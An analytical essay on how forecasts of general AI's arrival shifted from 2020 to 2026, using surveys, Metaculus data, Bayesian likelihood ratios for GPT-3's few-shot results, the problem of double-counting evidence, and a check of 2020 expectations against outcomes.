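Researchers' forecasts barely moved in the first two years after GPT-3. Researchers were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used this definition in a survey of authors from two leading conferences, 352 of whom replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey, with slightly different wording, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast was still 2060 in 2022 but fell to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Few-shot benchmark scores had been public for two years by the 2022 survey without visibly changing the combined forecast, though the surveys reached different people and did not isolate the reasons for their answers.

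The wording of the question mattered more than any of these revisions. In the 2023 survey, forecasters gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation was 69 years later, in 2116. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

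On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021 and then fell again, according to a comment under *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*. The commenter wondered whether the wait for GPT-4 explained the rise. Another commenter warned that the question required only four tasks, that AI had almost solved them, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Someone later fitted a straight line to Metaculus dates, found that they moved 5.5 years earlier each year, and extrapolated to AGI in October 2025. That calculation measured how fast forecasters were changing their minds rather than how fast AI was improving.

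### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters who revised their estimates in 2026 mostly cited agents and their effects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher raised their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, citing agents' success on very large software jobs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of data on the length of tasks that models can complete. An automated coder is a system that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so.

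In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he shortened his forecast by about a year in July. His reasons included useful agents arriving about a year early, AI companies' rapidly rising revenue, and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every four months, as he had expected, so this didn't change his forecast. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

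*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in the second half of 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In January 2025 he had said three to five years, or early 2028 to early 2030. The new range falls inside the old one and has almost the same midpoint, so he became more confident about the timing without moving his average estimate earlier. His co-founder Shane Legg has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

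In the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was November 2030 for the first general AI system and September 2027 for a weaker version. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* had reported an earlier forecast of January 2026 for the weaker version, about 25 years sooner than the forecast from early 2020. That date then slipped by 20 months, even though AI was improving rapidly.

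Other forecasters remain far more cautious. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that a median date represents gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to beat a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

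The panel's short-term forecasts were too low. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to discount the panel's near-term caution, but a weaker reason to discount its view of how much must still change before AI can do every kind of office job.

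That longer-term disagreement predates the latest results. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question, and they had access to much the same public evidence.

### How much one result can move a forecast

Suppose that in early 2020 a forecaster gave a 25% chance to the hypothesis H that scaled-up language models will lead to general AI within ten years. The odds were 1 to 3. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

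$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}.$$

Here E is GPT-3's few-shot success. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of that success if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With a ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 3, a probability of 50%. With a ratio of 1.2, they become 1.2 to 3, a probability of about 29%. The table adds an intermediate case and shows what the forecaster should have concluded if GPT-3 had failed.

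| Chance of success if H is true | If H is false | Ratio | Probability of H after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 40% | 6% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% | 12% |

The last column helps check whether an update is too large. Someone who thinks GPT-3's success justified doubling the probability, given the chances in the top row, must also accept that failure would have cut it from 25% to 5%. If they would have dismissed a failure because the next model might succeed, they should use a smaller ratio, unless they thought success was unlikely in either case.

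Gwern's argument for scale supports a ratio of 3 or more. In 2020, the main alternative to the scaling hypothesis was that each kind of task would need its own labelled data or a new design. If that were true, a network trained only to predict text should not have been able to do dozens of tasks from a prompt, and larger models should not have gained more from examples. The scaling hypothesis had led people to expect something like these results, and they appeared at the first serious attempt.

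Nostalgebraist objected that GPT-2 and existing trends already pointed to most of these results. If that is right, people who expected language models to lead to AGI and people who didn't could both have predicted them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the results barely favour either view.

Cotra's ratio is also close to 1, but her reason is that the examples test only seconds of learning. Someone who speaks English and French, for instance, understands a translation prompt almost immediately. Cotra wanted to know whether models could master a skill that takes a person hours to learn, and by 2022 she had seen little sign that they could. Her example of better evidence was a model that trains on several video games and then learns a new one decently within a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games in 2026 come fairly close, although those games are small puzzles. Someone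 who shares her view should therefore give those results much more weight than GPT-3's scores.

A ratio of 1 or less fits the view Marcus and Davis argued for in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), that GPT-3 had learned how people use words and nothing about the world. Such a system would write fluently and do well on many benchmarks but also make absurd mistakes. When a prompt described someone with a cold adding a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinking it, GPT-3 continued "You are now dead." It chose the right answer when the prompt listed "safe" and "dangerous" as options. Marcus and Davis replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is their best point, because an ability is worth much less if nobody can rely on it.

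But their evidence was thin. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran a few prompts for them. GPT-3 was also a base model continuing a story, and a sudden death is not very strange in a story.

Dividing a forecaster's odds after a revision by their odds before it gives the total strength of everything that changed their mind.

| Forecaster | Event | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
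| Forum reader, 2020 | Human-level AI within 10 years | about 16% | 50% | 5.3 |
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| Irpan, 2020 to 2024 | AGI by 2035 | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | about 15% | just under 30% | about 2.4 |

The reader's 16% assumes that AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't already, and a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Cotra's ratio reflects her lowered bar as well as new results. Even so, a ratio of 3 for few-shot learning alone would make it as informative as everything Irpan saw in the next three and a half years, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

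That seems too high, given that task recognition explains most of the 2020 benchmark gains from examples. But recognition requires a model that can do the tasks, and it was a discovery that one network could learn so many of them by predicting text. Someone who had expected each task to need separate training could reasonably have used a ratio of about 1.5 to 2, which would have raised a probability of 25% to between 33% and 40%. A ratio of 1.2 is more reasonable for someone who had closely followed GPT-2 and the trends.

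The forum reader's ten-year forecast runs to 2030 and may well come true. That would not show that GPT-3's scores justified such a large change in the forecast, because progress since GPT-3 has also depended on reinforcement learning and better algorithms, and the scores provided little evidence about either.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratios for two results can be multiplied only if the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, and benchmark scores rarely are. Multiplying ratios of 1.2 from ten benchmarks gives 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which would raise a 25% probability to 67%. Doing the same with all 42 benchmarks that Brown and colleagues averaged would raise it to 99.9%. But if the scores rose together because one model had become better at predicting text, the first benchmark provides nearly all the evidence, and the probability should stay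 close to 29%.

The correct ratio for a second benchmark is

$$\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{not }H)},$$

which asks how surprising the second score is to someone who has already seen the first. Another reading test adds very little. A test of an unfamiliar game or a month of office work adds more, because a model that reads well might still fail it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected advanced AI soon predicted 2025's benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. If both groups expected the same scores, the scores don't help decide between the two views and should not have changed either group's long-term forecast much. The comparison covers a limited range of views, since 90% of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

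The other error is to keep counting few-shot results after better evidence is available. An employer may hire someone because of a good exam result, but after five years of watching them work, the employer learns almost nothing more from the exam. In 2020, few-shot scores mattered to forecasts mainly as a hint that models might one day do many kinds of useful work. By late 2026, people could observe that work directly, including the 41.3% of freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed.

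Suppose the few-shot results have a likelihood ratio of 2 and the results from real work have a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying both ratios into the odds raises a probability of 25% to 73%. If the few-shot results mattered only because they suggested that models would become good at real work, they add nothing once the results from real work are known, and the probability rises only to 57%. GPT-3's scores would still count separately if they were evidence for something that real work does not test, such as the ability to learn quickly from very few examples. But the experiments with altered labels and rules test that ability better.

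Expert opinion can cause the same problem. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and see many of the same results, which also influence Metaculus forecasters. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the date than it would be if they had reached it from separate evidence.

### The form of advanced AI

A forecast could be right about when advanced AI arrives but wrong about the form it takes. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or training another service. The collection would be general because it could produce a new service for any new task. Drexler's best argument was that people already develop AI as tools for particular jobs, and that automating this development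 would speed it up without anyone having to build an independent agent.

GPT-3 was evidence against one version of this picture, in which developers train a separate system for each job. It used the same weights for every task, and the leading systems of 2026 still rely on broad models. However, a broad model can also provide narrow services, answering a million separate requests, keeping nothing from any of them and stopping when each is finished. A harness can give several copies of a model different roles, as Frieder's ARC system did. Few-shot learning was therefore evidence for broad models over narrow ones, but it did not indicate whether developers would use them as bounded services or as agents that pursue a goal for months.

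GPT-3 was also evidence that advanced AI could get much of its ability from human writing. In 2020, Irpan thought it would be much harder than it sounds to give a text predictor any sense of intent. He had changed his mind by 2024, because fine-tuning on examples of instructions had made a model with 1.5 billion weights outperform an untuned one with 175 billion. Marcus and Davis had doubted that text could teach a model about the world at all. Wiblin describes how an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It listed the possible approaches, ruled them out one by one, and succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Everything it used was already in the human literature, but nobody had put it together. A system trained largely on human writing can therefore go beyond what people have written, at least where it can search for a long time and recognise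 success.

AI abilities have developed far less evenly than people often expected in 2020, when many imagined AGI reaching human level at everything at about the same time. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Wiblin thinks models improve fastest on tasks with plentiful feedback, such as programming. If training on those tasks also improves work without clear feedback, the same methods may be enough for general AI. If it doesn't, the result could be a superhuman programmer that is still mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin considers this second possibility one of the main reasons AGI could still take until the mid-2030s. Another is that a shortage of computing power for experiments might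 limit progress even after AI automates the research.

It is also unclear where advanced systems will store what they learn. Dwarkesh (2025) sees the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle. When he writes an essay with a language model, its suggestions become good after he has rewritten several paragraphs, but the model loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. He expects written summaries to preserve such knowledge poorly in fields other than software. Cotra in effect replies that the first transformative systems may not need to learn efficiently. Models that learned programming through very expensive training could speed up AI research, which could then produce systems that learn more as people do. On her account, efficient learning arrives after AI has begun to transform the world, whereas Dwarkesh thinks the lack of it delays that transformation.

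### Expectations from 2020

Several specific expectations can now be checked.

| Expectation in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One network design could handle text, images and audio (Irpan) | Correct |
| Generating code could become a critical tool for routine programming (Irpan) | Correct, and agents now do much more than routine programming |
| A popular AI product might pay for further scaling, though this was unlikely (Irpan) | It happened within a few years |
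| More data would not make models trustworthy (Marcus and Davis) | Partly correct, since models are far more capable but still unreliable |
| Spending on training and the price of computation (Cotra) | Close |
| Algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year (Cotra) | Far too low |

The last two rows come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which puts the actual improvement in algorithms at about 200% a year. Over five years, a given amount of computation becomes 3.7 times as useful at 30% annual growth and 243 times as useful at 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

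GPT-3 drew attention to scale, and Irpan's estimate of computation's share of progress rose from 65% in 2020 to 80% in 2024. By December 2026, Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.
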